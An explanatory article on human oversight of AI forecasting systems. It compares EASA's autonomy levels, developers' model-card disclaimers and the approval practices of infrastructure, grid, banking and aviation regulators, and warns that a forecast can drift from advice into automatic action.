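The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels by how they divide work between people and software. Suppose a model forecasts that too many aircraft will reach an airport at 6 p.m.

| EASA level | What the software could do about the congestion |
|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Show the forecast, or suggest which departures to delay |
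| 2: human–AI teaming | Delay some departures itself while a controller monitors it and can take over |
| 3: advanced automation | Manage the delays largely by itself |

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives detailed guidance, including what evidence the agency expects from developers, only for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Developers of level 3 systems have much less guidance. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it designed to fit the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

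A scale like this is more specific than the advice to keep a human in the loop, a phrase that can describe anything from a controller who makes every decision to one who glances at a screen. Under the scale, an aviation company has to state which tasks the software performs and what the person can still do. But the level alone doesn't measure the danger, because software that only suggests a wrong altitude can do more harm than software that automatically delays a flight by five minutes.

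### What developers tell their users

Developers of forecasting models leave most of the responsibility to the user. Salesforce presents Moirai as a research release in its model card, the page describing the model to people who download it. It recommends that users evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness before deployment and take particular care where errors could affect people's lives, rights or safety. Google says the public version of TimesFM is not an officially supported product.

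These warnings are reasonable, because a developer can't know whether someone will use a model to forecast ice cream sales or blood glucose. But they don't specify a test to run or a result to aim for. A hospital that downloads a model would get more help from knowing how often actual values in medical data fell at or below the model's 95% quantile.

### Approving the action or approving the model

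| Field | Before the system goes into use | Before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (CISA) | Tests away from live equipment, then in production | A person takes part in most active control |
| Electricity (NERC) | Compliance with the existing standards | The operator has the final input |
| Banking (Federal Reserve, Bank of England) | Validation by qualified reviewers | No approval needed |
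| Aviation (EASA) | Evidence suited to the level of AI | A person decides at level 1, and monitors at level 2 |
| Developers (Salesforce) | The user's own evaluation | Left to the user |

The differences partly reflect how often decisions arise and how dangerous they are. A bank may produce thousands of credit scores a day, too many for anyone to examine properly. An order to disconnect a district is rare and dangerous, and staff often have several minutes to consider it. But the two kinds of approval also catch different errors. A control-room operator may know that a sensor was replaced this morning, long after the model was validated. A validator who examines 10,000 past forecasts can find that they consistently underestimate evening peaks, which an operator who sees one forecast at a time would probably miss.

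An organization that relies on only one of them should know what it is giving up. For the city's standby power, the operator could validate the model once a year, let it make small purchases by itself and ask staff to approve disconnections.

A forecast approved as advice can also begin to trigger actions without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a bank validates a forecast of trading losses that its risk managers read each morning. A year later, a programmer connects the forecast to software that sells shares whenever the predicted loss passes a limit. The model is unchanged and its validation still on file, but nobody has tested what happens when it triggers sales during a crash. Under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. A grid operator or hospital could do the same by treating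 a model's first automatic action as a new use, even if its forecasts have been reliable for years.
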